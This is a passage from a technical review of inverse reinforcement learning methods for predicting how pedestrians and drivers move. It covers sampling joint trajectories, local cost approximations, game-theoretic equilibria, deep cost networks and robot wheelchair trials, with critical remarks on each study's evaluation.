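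Using only the lowest-cost trajectory in each class partly avoids the problem of near-duplicates. The many similar paths through a wide gap all belong to one class, so their number does not raise its probability. The row of plants along route C would still inflate that route's probability, because the lanes on either side of the plants are two classes.

The number of classes grows exponentially with the number of people and obstacles. Four people form six pairs, and each pair can pass on the left or right, which allows up to 64 combinations. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore consider only the likely classes. Their program draws a Voronoi diagram, whose lines run midway between neighbouring obstacles, and uses these lines as a network of routes. Each route that never revisits a junction passes the obstacles in a different way, and the program keeps the few shortest routes for each person.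 Wherever two people's routes bring them close together, it adds a version in which they pass each other on the other side.

### Sampling joint trajectories

Fitting the weights requires the model's average features, as before, but there is no backward pass for splines. Kretzschmar and colleagues estimate the averages from random samples. A simple sampler changes the current trajectory at random and accepts or rejects the result according to its probability. This works badly here because most random changes make people move jerkily or come too close, and the sampler rejects nearly all of them.

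*Hybrid Monte Carlo* makes better proposals by using the slope of the cost. One can picture a ball on a landscape in which every point is a joint trajectory and the height is its cost. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its roll for several steps, and proposes the trajectory where it ends up. With the energy defined as the cost plus half the squared momentum, the probability of accepting the proposal is

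min(1, exp(energy before − energy after)).

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so every proposal would pass. The test corrects for the errors that come from simulating in finite steps.

The sampler tends to stay in one passing class because moving to another means going through high-cost near-collisions. In theory it would eventually reach the other classes, but in practice this could take far too long. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore start a separate run in each class, at its lowest-cost trajectory, so no run needs to switch classes.

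A 2012 method from the same group, by Kuderer and colleagues, represented each class by its lowest-cost trajectory instead of sampling. According to Kretzschmar and colleagues, this underestimates the features and gives too much probability to very unlikely classes, probably because people walk less smoothly than the lowest-cost trajectory. A model that has only the lowest-cost trajectories can match the recorded averages only by giving more probability to high-cost classes.

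### Tests on walkers and judges

Kretzschmar and colleagues used two sets of recordings. For the first, four people spent an hour in a room of about 11 by 8 metres, reading and memorising newspaper articles posted at numbered places. At a signal, all four walked to their next article and had to avoid each other. Motion capture recorded 81 joint trajectories. The second set comes from 12 minutes at the hotel entrance in the ETH collection and has 71 joint trajectories, each with three to five people.

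The researchers divided each set into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. They compared their model with the 2012 method, social forces and reciprocal velocity obstacles, after tuning the last two on the same features. Their model had the smallest errors in matching the recorded features and in predicting positions up to about four seconds ahead. They point out that only the position errors make a fair comparison, because the other methods are not designed to match features. The motion capture test involved the same four people throughout, so it tested the model on new encounters but not on new people.

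They then asked ten judges to tell real walks from computed ones. Each judge watched 40 animations, ten from each of four sources, for a total of 100 verdicts per source.

| Source of the paths | Judged to be human |
|---|---|
| Recorded people | 79% |
| Kretzschmar and colleagues' model | 68% |
| The 2012 method | 40% |
| Social forces | 35% |

The real walks scored 79%, so a perfect imitation would too. With 100 verdicts each, the 11-point gap between the model and real people could be due to chance, but the model's lead over the other two methods is statistically significant. A robot that looks human in an animation may still be uncomfortable to walk beside, but the test captures some of what an average error in metres misses, such as how people vary from one encounter to the next.

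Two assumptions limit these results. In both data sets, the model received each person's last recorded position as their goal. When goals are unknown, Kretzschmar and colleagues extend the Bayes' rule formula to joint trajectories. The model also assumes that people cooperate, moving so that everyone can reach their goal as comfortably as possible. Kretzschmar and colleagues consider this reasonable for an office but not for an evacuation, where people put themselves first.

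People do not always cooperate to avoid a collision, even in an office. In one trial with a robotic wheelchair, the model predicted that a pedestrian would pass an obstacle on one side, but he insisted on the other. The wheelchair could update its plan five times a second, so it changed sides and gave way. Frequent updates can make up for a wrong prediction if there is still time to move.

### Looking only near the demonstrations

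Sampling whole encounters takes a lot of computation. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid it by looking only at the shape of the cost around each demonstration. They describe a path by its actions, for example the accelerations at each time step. Near the recorded actions, they replace the cost with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, whose partition function has a known formula. With their rewards turned into costs, the result is

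ln P(demonstration) ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln|H| − (n/2) ln 2π.

Here g is the slope of the cost at the demonstration, H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures curvature, |H| is the determinant of H, and n is the number of action values. The first term is zero if the demonstration lies at the bottom of a valley in the cost, and falls as the demonstration moves up the side. The second term is larger for steeper valleys. The best weights therefore put the demonstrations near the bottom of valleys that are as steep as the data allow.

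Suppose people like to pass a pillar at 0.8 metres, and the cost of passing at x metres is ½θ(x − 0.8)². The slope is θ(x − 0.8) and the curvature is θ. Four people pass at 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 metres, so the average squared deviation is 0.025. Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood is

−½ × 0.025 × θ + ½ ln θ,

which is highest at θ = 1/0.025 = 40. If the clearances were twice as scattered, θ would be 10. If everyone passed at exactly 0.8 metres, no finite θ would be best, much as with the lobby weights when nobody takes route C.

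The method only needs each demonstration to be *locally* optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. This assumption suits pedestrians, who may pass each other on the left or the right but would collide if they took a path in between. Either choice can be a local minimum of the cost.

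However, the fit does not account for how often people choose each valley. Whether 50 or 90 people in 100 pass on the right, the formula compares each person's path only with small variations of it. A feature for the side of passing would have the same value for all these variations, so it would have no slope or curvature, and its weight would drop out of the likelihood. Unlike Kretzschmar and colleagues' model, this one therefore cannot learn a habit of keeping right.

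The formula also fails if a demonstration lies on a ridge of the cost function, as it would if two people headed straight for each other and a sidestep either way would lower the cost. |H| may then be negative, so its logarithm is undefined. This easily happens early in the search, when the weights are still poor. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that has no slope at the demonstrations but curves upwards in every direction. They double its weight until all the demonstrations lie in valleys, then gradually reduce it to zero as the weights on the real features improve.

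The calculation is fast. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the path's length, or in proportion to the length if we assume that positions depend linearly on the actions. This assumption is exact for a walker whose acceleration is constant during each time step.

### A feature that anticipates collisions

Gonon and Billard used this approximation to fit a single cost function for everyone in a crowd. They first objected that earlier work used features, such as 1/distance², that depend only on where people are. Walkers, however, avoid collisions by looking ahead and adjusting how closely they will pass.

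An earlier empirical study of crowds found that the interaction between two walkers depends on the time left until they would collide, τ, and grows roughly as 1/τ² when τ is short. The interaction is awkward to fit because it drops suddenly to zero when a small turn takes the pair off their collision course. Gonon and Billard made this drop smooth, so that the feature has a slope and a curvature everywhere. The difference from a distance measure is clear for people who walk at 1.34 metres per second and would collide if their centres came within 0.4 metres.

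| Situation | 1/distance² | 1/τ² |
|---|---|---|
| Walking towards each other, 8 m apart | 0.016 | 0.12 |
| Walking towards each other, 2 m apart | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| Friends side by side, 0.7 m apart | 2.0 | 0 |

The friends have by far the highest value on the distance measure but none on the anticipating measure. The oncoming pair already has a noticeable value on the anticipating measure at 8 metres.

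The full cost has three more features: acceleration, the difference between a person's actual and desired velocity, and an ordinary distance measure. Gonon and Billard fitted one version with squared acceleration and another with a smoothed absolute value. With the features on a common scale, the anticipating feature had about 20 times the weight of the distance measure in the first version and 7 times in the second. Anticipation therefore explained more of the avoidance than closeness did. However, the two measures overlap, so the exact ratios may not mean much.

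The training set had only 22 samples of 4.8 seconds each, from a corridor in a shopping mall. Fitting took between four and seven minutes. The researchers sorted the samples by time and assigned them alternately to the training and test sets, so anyone who spent more than a few seconds in the corridor could appear in both. For these samples, they also started the search for each predicted trajectory from the real trajectory. A low error therefore shows that the cost has a local minimum close to what people did, but not that the model could have predicted it.

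The 99 test samples from the ETH collection are better evidence, because they come from another place and the search started from zero acceleration. If everyone had kept a constant velocity, there would have been 38 collisions. The two learned models produced 4 and 0, and the real people had 2. Both models also predicted positions more accurately than assuming constant velocity did. The goals supplied to the models helped somewhat, since Gonon and Billard inferred them from the direction each person faced in the later half of her track.

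For predictions less than four seconds ahead, both models had smaller errors than Kretzschmar and colleagues had reported. Gonon and Billard expect the earlier method to be more accurate beyond that, because it receives the exact end point of every path and its errors shrink again as people approach that point. But the two sets of errors may come from different ETH scenes, since Kretzschmar and colleagues used the hotel entrance and Gonon and Billard describe their recording as a university campus.

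### Five trials in a corridor

Gonon and Billard also used the learned cost function to control a robotic wheelchair, which drove about 15 metres along a usually busy university corridor. A laser sensor tracked people's legs. The controller repeatedly computed the lowest-cost joint trajectory for the wheelchair and up to three pedestrians, and steered the wheelchair along its part of that trajectory. The wheelchair completed four of five trials and averaged 0.82 metres per second across all five.

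In the fifth, the supervisor stopped the wheelchair when it tried to pass between two people who were standing too close together, one of whom was distracted and had not seen it. Gonon and Billard list several causes. The tracker registered a standing person as moving, the smoothed feature was inaccurate at short range, and the wheelchair followed its planned paths imprecisely. The plan also relied on the distracted person to step aside. A shared cost divides the work of avoiding collisions among everyone, so the wheelchair does too little if someone doesn't react. Reciprocal velocity obstacles have the same weakness.

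Pedestrians generally did more to avoid the wheelchair than it did to avoid them. At one point it turned to pass a pedestrian on the less efficient side, across the path she had already chosen. Gonon and Billard observe that the wheelchair's plans could alternate between passing on the left and on the right, in which case it did neither properly. This can happen because the method searches locally for the lowest-cost trajectory, so a small change in the measurements can lead it to a different local minimum. They recommend making the robot stick to one side. Five trials are too few to show how often such faults occur, and in one of them the supervisor deliberately played the part of a pedestrian.

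### A separate cost for each person

A shared cost applies one set of weights to the whole group, and everyone acts to keep the total low. But a nurse in a hurry and a visitor who is nervous of robots might weigh the same encounter quite differently. Game theory describes what happens when each person minimises their own cost. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the method to cooperative and non-cooperative games. In the cooperative version, people reach a *Pareto efficient* outcome, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the non-cooperative version, they reach a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can lower their own cost by changing only their own behaviour.

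A Nash equilibrium may not be Pareto efficient. Suppose two people meet in a corridor, and each person's cost is 0 if both step right, 1 if both step left and 5 if they collide. Both stepping left is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would cause a collision. It is not Pareto efficient, because both would have lower costs if they stepped right.

People don't calculate equilibria exactly, so Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, define a noisy version that they call the *entropic cost equilibrium*. Each person chooses an action with probability

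P(action) ∝ exp(−expected cost of the action),

where the expected cost is an average over what the others might do. Their probabilities depend on hers in the same way, so all of them have to fit together.

In the corridor, let p be the probability that each person steps right. Stepping right then has an expected cost of 5(1 − p), and stepping left costs 5p + (1 − p). The equilibrium condition is

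p = 1/(1 + exp(4 − 9p)).

It has three solutions, in which people keep right 99.3%, 39.9% and 2.2% of the time. In the second, they collide 48% of the time. So the costs alone do not determine what people will do, which adds another ambiguity to the inverse problem.

None of the solutions resembles the joint model at the start of this section, in which people pass on either side and collide only 1% of the time. Under Mehr and colleagues' definition, people choose their actions independently at each moment, so they cannot agree on a side in a single step, but they can do so over several steps because each sees which way the other has begun to move.

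Mehr and colleagues find the equilibrium by working backwards from the end of the encounter. If movement is linear, costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, each person's choices follow a Gaussian distribution, which the method can compute exactly. For other problems, the method repeatedly solves an approximation with linear movement and quadratic costs. To learn the costs, it adjusts each person's weights until that person's average features in the model match the recorded ones.

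In simulated encounters involving two or three agents, this method recovered the agents' costs more accurately than methods that ignore the interaction. Mehr and colleagues also tested it on recordings of car traffic, where it predicted nearly as well as a standard hand-designed model of how drivers follow the car in front. They did not test it on pedestrians, who have no lanes and can change direction more freely than cars.

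### Separate costs for pedestrians

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* applies this formulation to a busy campus intersection. It argues that people differ in how much they mind risk or delay, so a single cost function should fail in dense crowds.

To use Mehr and colleagues' solution, the researchers had to assume how pedestrians move. They assumed constant velocity, which caused a numerical problem. The method models each person's possible actions as a Gaussian, whose covariance matrix describes how much the parts of the action vary and how they vary together. It calculates this matrix by inverting another one that depends on the curvature of the cost. When people walk almost straight at a steady speed, the cost has hardly any curvature, so the inversion can fail or give an impossible covariance matrix.

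The remedy is to add something to the diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ:

adjusted Σ = Σ + g(diagonal of Σ) × I,

where g is a function that the researchers choose and I is the identity matrix. For example, suppose both parts of an action have a variance of 0.09 and their covariance is 0.10. In one direction the variance is then 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, which is impossible. Adding 0.02 to the diagonal raises it to +0.01 and makes the matrix usable.

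Adding a positive number to the diagonal increases the variances, yet the paper says this trades accuracy for tractability because it reduces the randomness of people's actions. That description would fit an addition to the curvature matrix, as in Levine and Koltun's method, because greater curvature reduces variation. Levine and Koltun also remove their addition by the end of the fit, whereas this one stays. The researchers chose g by trial and judgement and do not report which function they used.

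An earlier version, *Towards Imitation Learning in Real World Unstructured Social Mini-Games in Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024), reports using the identity matrix as a constant covariance, which gives everyone the same amount of randomness at every moment. It also reports minimising the distance between predicted and recorded paths directly, because people's true costs were unknown. The later paper describes feature matching instead. If its results still come from minimising distance, training minimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures, and low errors are weak evidence that the weights describe what people care about.

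### How much the errors fell

The table gives the distance in metres between predicted and real positions, averaged over the whole path (ADE) and at its end (FDE). The intersection data are called Speedway.

| Test data | One cost for everyone, ADE/FDE | Separate costs, ADE/FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Speedway | 0.40/0.80 | 0.26/0.60 |
| ETH and UCY, five scenes | 0.52/1.17 | 0.22/0.36 |
| Published average of all six | 0.50/1.11 | 0.23/0.39 |

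The abstract reports an improvement of more than a factor of two on Speedway, but the published errors there fell by 35% and 25%, or factors of 1.5 and 1.3. The improvement does exceed a factor of two on the ETH and UCY scenes, but the paper describes those crowds as sparse. If a shared cost failed mainly in dense crowds, the gain should have been largest at the Speedway intersection, but it was smallest there.

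On Speedway, the model with separate costs used only a handful of features but also beat seven neural networks, the best of which had errors of 0.29 and 0.69 metres.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from giving people separate costs. The paper attributes its single-cost baseline to Gonon and Billard in the results table, but to Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper in a figure. Gonon and Billard's method already predicts everyone's paths jointly, so a comparison with it doesn't test the effect of modeling interaction. The two methods also differ in their features and in how they assume people move. The new model's features include the distance to each person's goal, whereas Gonon and Billard use a desired velocity. If the goals were the ends of the recorded tracks, the distance feature alone could explain much of the drop in final error. A cleaner experiment would fit the new model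 twice, once with separate weights for each person and once with shared weights.

Separate weights are also hard to use in practice, because a robot has none for a stranger. It has to either start from an average over other people, which brings back a single cost function, or estimate the stranger's weights in the few seconds before the two pass each other.

### From 20 tracks to 500 encounters

The researchers built the 500 examples in the Speedway data from only 20 pedestrian tracks, five in each of four directions, that remained after cleaning. They formed four groups of three directions, such as west, east and south. Within each group, they combined one track from each direction in every possible way, which gave 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 examples. Each track appears in 75 of the 500 examples.

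The paper does not say that the people in a combination crossed the intersection together. All 125 combinations in a group could be real encounters only if all 15 people were there at once, but the 2024 version says that an interaction usually involves two to four people. Most of the combinations are therefore probably artificial. In those, a person who seems to step aside for another was reacting to someone else or to nobody, so a closeness cost fitted to them partly reflects coincidences. This is a serious problem for a data set meant to show how people interact.

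The combinations also make it difficult to separate training from testing. The paper mentions a 60–40 split in a paragraph about training the neural networks but doesn't specify what the researchers split. Any split that uses all 500 combinations must put some tracks on both sides, because every track in a group appears with every track from the other two directions. If the researchers divided the combinations at random, the chance that a given track never appeared in training is 0.4⁷⁵, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Practically every test example would consist of three tracks that also appeared in training.

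This would affect the neural networks too, and perhaps more, since they can memorise paths more easily than a model with a few weights. The ranking on Speedway might therefore stay the same under a stricter test, but the errors are weak evidence of how well any of the models would predict the paths of new people.

Splitting the tracks before combining them would avoid the overlap between training and test data. With three tracks per direction for training and two for testing, each group yields 27 training combinations and 8 test combinations. Across the four groups, that leaves 108 training combinations from the walks of 12 people and 32 test combinations from the walks of 8 others, out of the original 500.

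## Replacing hand-chosen features with a neural network

Nearly all the cost functions described so far are weighted sums of features that a researcher chose. With such a sum, a close pass adds the same amount whether the robot is parked or moving, unless the researcher adds a feature for the combination. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) uses a neural network to learn such combinations. The network passes the features of a map cell through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function between the layers, and outputs one number for the cell. The paper treats this number as a reward, but this report treats it as a cost.

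### From visit counts to network weights

The step from the linear method is short. Treat the number of visits to each cell s as a feature, whose weight is the cell's cost c(s). The gradient of the log-likelihood is then

∂ℓ/∂c(s) = (predicted visits to s) − (recorded visits to s).

If the model sends more people through a cell than actually walked there, the cell's cost should rise. A map can have thousands of cells, and few data sets could settle a separate cost for each. The network therefore computes all the costs from the cells' features, using one shared set of weights θ. The chain rule gives the gradient for these weights:

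∂ℓ/∂θ = Σ (predicted visits to s − recorded visits to s) × ∂c(s)/∂θ, summed over all cells s.

The first factor comes from the backward and forward passes on the grid, which Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted from Kitani and colleagues. The second comes from *backpropagation*, the standard way to compute how each weight affects a network's output. If the network is a single weighted sum, ∂c(s)/∂θ is the cell's feature list, and the formula reduces to the familiar difference in average features.

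The lobby can show one cell going through an update. Suppose the network has a single hidden unit h, and each cell has two features, its nearness to a robot x₁ and its nearness to a wall x₂:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)
c = v × h

The weights start at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.4 and v = 0.5. A cell that only route A crosses, beside the second robot, has x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, so h is 1 and the cost is 0.5. In the recordings, 30% of people took route A. If the model currently predicts 50%, the cell's error is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. The table shows each weight's update, which is this error times the weight's effect on the cost, times a step size of 0.5.

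| Weight | Effect on the cell's cost | Gradient | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | h = 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| w₁ | v × x₁ = 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| w₂ | v × x₂ = 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.425 |

The new weights give the cell a cost of 0.63, so the model will predict fewer people there. A real update adds up the contributions of all the cells before changing the weights. On the stretch that only route B uses, the model predicts too few people, so the errors there are negative and lower the costs.

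Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on artificial maps, with demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. On one map, every cell was randomly red or blue. A cell was good if exactly four of the nine cells in the block around it were blue, bad if five were, and neutral otherwise. A weighted sum of the nine colours can't represent this rule, because a cell's value rises when the number of blue cells reaches four and falls when it reaches five. The network learned the rule and outperformed both the linear method and one based on Gaussian processes.

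On an easier map, where the reward depended on distances to coloured objects, the Gaussian process method did well with few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it. The network needed even more when given the objects' raw positions instead of precomputed distances. Wulfmeier and colleagues expect this need for more demonstrations not to matter for robots that gather their own data, but it matters for pedestrians because recordings of people walking around robots are scarce.

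### What the network gives up

The log-likelihood is concave in the cell costs, but not in the network's weights. For example, if a network with weights v and w outputs the cost v × w, the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both give a cost of 2. If 2 fits the data best, both are maxima, but their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), gives 2.25 and fits worse. A concave function would be just as high at the midpoint. Training can therefore stop at different cost functions depending on the starting weights.

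The weights also stop being interpretable. In the linear model of the lobby, one close pass added as much cost as 2.4 metres of walking. A network has no single trade-off between the two. A modeller can change one input slightly and measure how the cost changes, but the result may differ from cell to cell.

Feature matching still holds in a weaker form, for features learned by the network instead of chosen by hand. The last layer is still a weighted sum of the last hidden units, so if training converges without a penalty on the weights, the model's average values for those units match the averages in the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the model incurs the same true cost as the walkers holds only if the true cost is a weighted sum of these learned features.

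The most troublesome drawback of using a network is that its costs for cells nobody visited are hard to predict. For example, nobody walks in a corner of the lobby with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and the model sends nobody there, so the corner's error is zero. The update above still raises its cost from 0.20 to 0.255, because the network uses the same weights for the corner and the cell beside the robot. A linear model also extends its costs to unvisited cells, but its weights show how. A network with many hidden units can give almost any cost to a combination of features that never occurred in the recordings. If many cells have costs near or below zero, Z may also become infinite.

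### Training without solving the planning problem each time

For a robot arm, or a walker whose speed and heading vary continuously, a full backward pass after every change to the costs is impractical. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from M sampled paths instead:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−cost(path)) / q(path),

where q(path) is the probability that the sampler produces that path. Dividing by q corrects for a sampler that favours the wrong paths. Suppose the current costs imply 30%, 50% and 20% for routes A, B and C, but the sampler sends 60 of 100 simulated walkers along A and 20 along each of the others. The weights are then in the ratio 0.5 to 2.5 to 1, and the weighted counts are 30, 50 and 20, as they should be. The correction fails if the sampler never takes C, and if it hardly ever takes B, the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted walks.

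Finn and colleagues therefore improve the sampler during training. After each change to the cost function, they use reinforcement learning to move the sampler part of the way towards low-cost paths before drawing new samples and updating the costs again. Gleave and Toyer explain that a few steps of reinforcement learning can be enough each time, since the weights correct for the remaining mismatch. With small batches, Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the samples. Otherwise training could lower the cost of the demonstrations without limit, because the estimate of Z would not reflect the change. They tested the method on real robot arms, for tasks such as placing a dish in a rack, but not on walking.

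Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted samples with a contest between a classifier and a policy. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from a recording and not from the policy π:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

Training adjusts f to distinguish the human's steps from the policy's, and the policy learns to take steps with a high score of f − ln π. If exp f is 0.5 for some step and the policy takes it 20% of the time, D, the estimated probability that the step came from the human, is 71%. The score is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92, so the policy learns to take the step more often. Once it takes the step half the time, D is 50% and the score is zero. The policy again only has to improve somewhat between updates of f, not be fully optimized. An earlier proposal classified whole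 paths instead of single steps, but in Fu and colleagues' experiments its estimates varied so much that it learned very poorly.

When training converges, f equals ln π, which describes people's behavior but doesn't isolate the reward behind it. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward for each state and a second term that subtracts an amount on entering a state and adds it back on leaving, which does not change which path is best. They prove that the first part recovers the true reward up to a constant if actions have deterministic results, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are suitably linked.

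An ordinary grid can fail the last condition. Gleave and Toyer point out that if the cells are coloured like a checkerboard, a walker who must move up, down, left or right always steps onto the opposite colour, so the links never join white cells to black ones. Letting the walker stand still solves this. They also warn that the proof connecting the classifier's training to maximum entropy likelihood assumes that f already has its intended final form, which nothing guarantees during training.

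### Millions of walkers in Osaka

In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, Fahad, Chen and Guo applied Wulfmeier and colleagues' method to a large open dataset of pedestrian tracks. The dataset came from a business centre in Osaka, where 49 range sensors tracked about 3.25 million people over 92 days. The researchers used a section with few fixed obstacles to focus on how people react to one another.

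The network still starts from hand-chosen features. Two circles around the walker, with radii of 3 and 5 metres, form ten zones. Yes-or-no features record whether each zone is occupied and the average direction and speed of the people in it. Three density features, the distance to the goal and a constant bring the total to 75. The network has two hidden layers, of 4,096 and 2,048 units, and about 8.7 million weights, compared with 75 for a weighted sum of the features.

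Fahad and colleagues trained the network on 10 million single steps in random order, which took about 20 hours on a workstation with two graphics processors. Because the other people move, the program replans at every time step, which the researchers consider a good approximation. They then simulated the walks of 1,500 people, supplying each person's start point, end point and number of steps. The table gives the errors in metres, with a separate column for the parts of a walk where the person changed direction.

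| Test | ADE | FDE | Average error while turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole walks, 16.3 m on average | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Walks cut to 4.8 seconds, 6.2 m on average | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Best published averages, 4.8 seconds, other data | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The last row comes from tests of several methods on five other data sets. Social LSTM, a recurrent neural network, had the lowest average for the first and third measures, and social forces had the lowest for the second. Fahad and colleagues say the different data rule out any claim of superiority. Social LSTM also predicts from past positions alone, without the end points, which is another reason for caution.

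The model also chose the correct next step 96.6% of the time. If the steps follow the recording rate of about 25 per second, someone walking at one metre per second moves only 4 centimetres per step, so repeating the previous step would usually be correct. The evaluation lacks the most useful comparison, which is with a weighted sum of the same 75 features fitted to the same walks. Without it, readers can't tell what the network's 8.7 million weights contributed.

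### A doorway and a handful of demonstrations

*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu et al., 2025) used far less data, with only 15 demonstration data points covering seven combinations of start and goal positions. In its simulation, a robot and a person approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and the person never backs off. The network receives an overhead picture of the scene, the past paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. It outputs a value for each cell of a 60-by-60 grid covering 6 by 6 metres.

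The few demonstrations leave most of the floor unvisited, so Kathuria and colleagues add artificial paths from six random positions near the robot's current one. Other researchers, working on highway driving, set the reward of unvisited states to zero, but Kathuria and colleagues think this suits roads better than rooms full of fixed obstacles. The artificial paths are noisy, so the fitted map has isolated cells with very different values from their neighbours, where the robot can get stuck.

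The smoothing is meant to remove these cells. For each pair of neighbouring cells whose costs differ by d, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

d² × exp(−distance²/2σ_s²) × exp(−d²/2σ_c²).

The first exponential gives nearby cells more weight, and the second shrinks the penalty when the difference is large. With σ_c = 1, and ignoring the distance factor, differences of 0.5, 1.4 and 4 have penalties of 0.22, 0.74 and 0.005. Training therefore evens out small irregularities but leaves a steep jump, such as the edge of a wall, almost unchanged. Kathuria and colleagues compare the smoothing to the safety margin that planners usually add around obstacles. But because the formula barely penalizes steep jumps, it does not by itself spread a wall's cost outwards.

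They tested the robot in the same doorway in 13 new episodes, running each five times. Every 0.2 seconds, the robot computed a new map and path, which it followed using ORCA, a hand-written collision avoidance method related to reciprocal velocity obstacles. Two baselines used ORCA with the shortest path. The first ended in a standoff in every episode except the three that required no negotiation. In the second, the robot went back to its start and waited if neither party had moved for ten seconds. This second baseline succeeded about 82% of the time, as did the learned costs without smoothing. The learned costs with smoothing succeeded about 92% of the time.

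The difference between 82% and 92% of 65 runs is about seven runs, which could be due to chance, particularly as repeated runs of one episode are not independent. The advantage in time is clearer. In the episodes with a standoff, the robot that backed off took about 30 seconds longer than the robots with learned costs and delayed the person by about 20 seconds. The learned costs made the robot wait to one side before a standoff began. A better rule for backing off might have done the same, though, because the one tested reacted only after ten seconds and then sent the robot back to its starting point, even if that was in the person's way. All the tests used one doorway and a simulated person, so they show that the learned costs work from new starting positions, but not that they work in new places.

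### Learning the path directly

Other methods do not infer a cost function. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (Kartal, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) argues that inverse reinforcement learning is inefficient because it repeatedly optimises a policy during training. The alternative that needs the least computation is *behaviour cloning*, which copies the demonstrator's actions, but errors build up once the robot leaves the recorded situations. Training a policy against a classifier can reduce this problem, but Kartal and colleagues describe such training as unstable and say it needs many new simulated runs.

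The paper's own method uses ordinary supervised learning on whole paths. One network compresses everyone's positions into a short code for the crowd. A second network receives a few moments from a demonstration and learns to predict the robot's position and the crowd code at any other moment, earlier or later. After training, it outputs the entire path without a planner.

A person steered a simulated robot through a warehouse for 160 demonstrations, which the researchers split into training, validation and test sets. The table shows averages over five repetitions. The last column shows how often the robot came within 1.2 metres of a pedestrian.

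| Method | Reached the goal | Collisions | Close approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 88.1% | 0.12 | 1.38 |
| Diffusion policy, 67 million weights | 90.6% | 0.07 | 1.31 |
| Behaviour cloning with crowd code | 97.5% | 0.03 | 1.38 |
| Whole paths with crowd code, 800,000 weights | 98.1% | 0.03 | 1.11 |

Nearly all the improvement in reaching the goal came from the crowd code, while learning whole paths mainly reduced close approaches. Learning whole paths mattered more in five-second extracts from real recordings, where the full method reached the goal 98% of the time and behaviour cloning without the crowd code reached it 53% of the time. The people in those extracts followed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the robot.

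None of these baselines uses inverse reinforcement learning, so the experiments do not measure the saving in computation. There is a saving, but its size depends on the map. On Kathuria and colleagues' grid, with five possible actions per cell, a hundred sweeps of the backward pass would take 1.8 million elementary steps. Computing the cost of a single cell with Fahad and colleagues' network takes 8.7 million multiplications. A graphics processor can do most of those multiplications at once, whereas the sweeps must run one after another, but on a small map planning still may not take most of the computation. Planning takes much more computation on large maps, or when moving people change the costs at every time step and each step needs its own plan.

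Keeping a cost function lets a planner combine it with a new wall or a strict safety rule. Kartal and colleagues included no fixed obstacles in their experiments and do not guarantee collision avoidance, which they intend to leave to a separate controller. Direct learning is simpler for a robot in open spaces with plenty of demonstrations. At a narrow doorway, the fixed surroundings determine which paths are possible, and a cost map represents those surroundings explicitly. Neither group tested the other's approach on its own task.

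### One inferred number inside a diffusion model

A compromise is to infer a very small cost function and leave the rest of the prediction to a network. Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, did this for cars on motorways. Their cost function has one unknown, an angle α that expresses how a driver weighs her own costs against other people's:

cost = cos α × own cost + sin α × others' cost.

The angle α describes how a driver weighs her own interests against those of others. At 0° she considers only herself, at 45° she weighs both equally, and at 90° she considers only others. The program starts with a prior over α and updates it by Bayes' rule, using the maximum entropy formula to calculate the likelihood of three seconds of observed driving. This lets it estimate a stranger's preference during the encounter, which is much harder with a full set of personal weights.

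The angle then goes into a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into a plausible path by removing a little noise at each step. The model also receives the recent movements of the cars and the planned path of the robot's own car, and predicts the next five seconds. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the model on two sets of motorway recordings, NGSIM and HighD. The errors are in metres.

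| Version | NGSIM, ADE/FDE | HighD, ADE/FDE |
|---|---|---|
| No angle and no planned path | 0.41/0.98 | 0.37/0.87 |
| Angle fixed at 0° | 0.33/0.80 | 0.30/0.81 |
| Angle fixed at 45° | 0.31/0.78 | 0.28/0.76 |
| Angle fixed at 90° | 0.36/0.89 | 0.32/0.82 |
| Inferred angle | 0.28/0.71 | 0.24/0.62 |

The inferred angle gives the lowest errors, but assuming 45° for everyone achieves about three quarters of the reduction in average error on NGSIM. Inferring each driver's angle reduces that error by a further 3 or 4 centimetres. Zhou and colleagues also report that their model needs only 120 denoising steps instead of 200. With 120 steps, however, the model is faster but loses most of its accuracy gain. Its errors on NGSIM are then 0.37 and 0.95 metres, not much better than those of the version without an angle or planned path.

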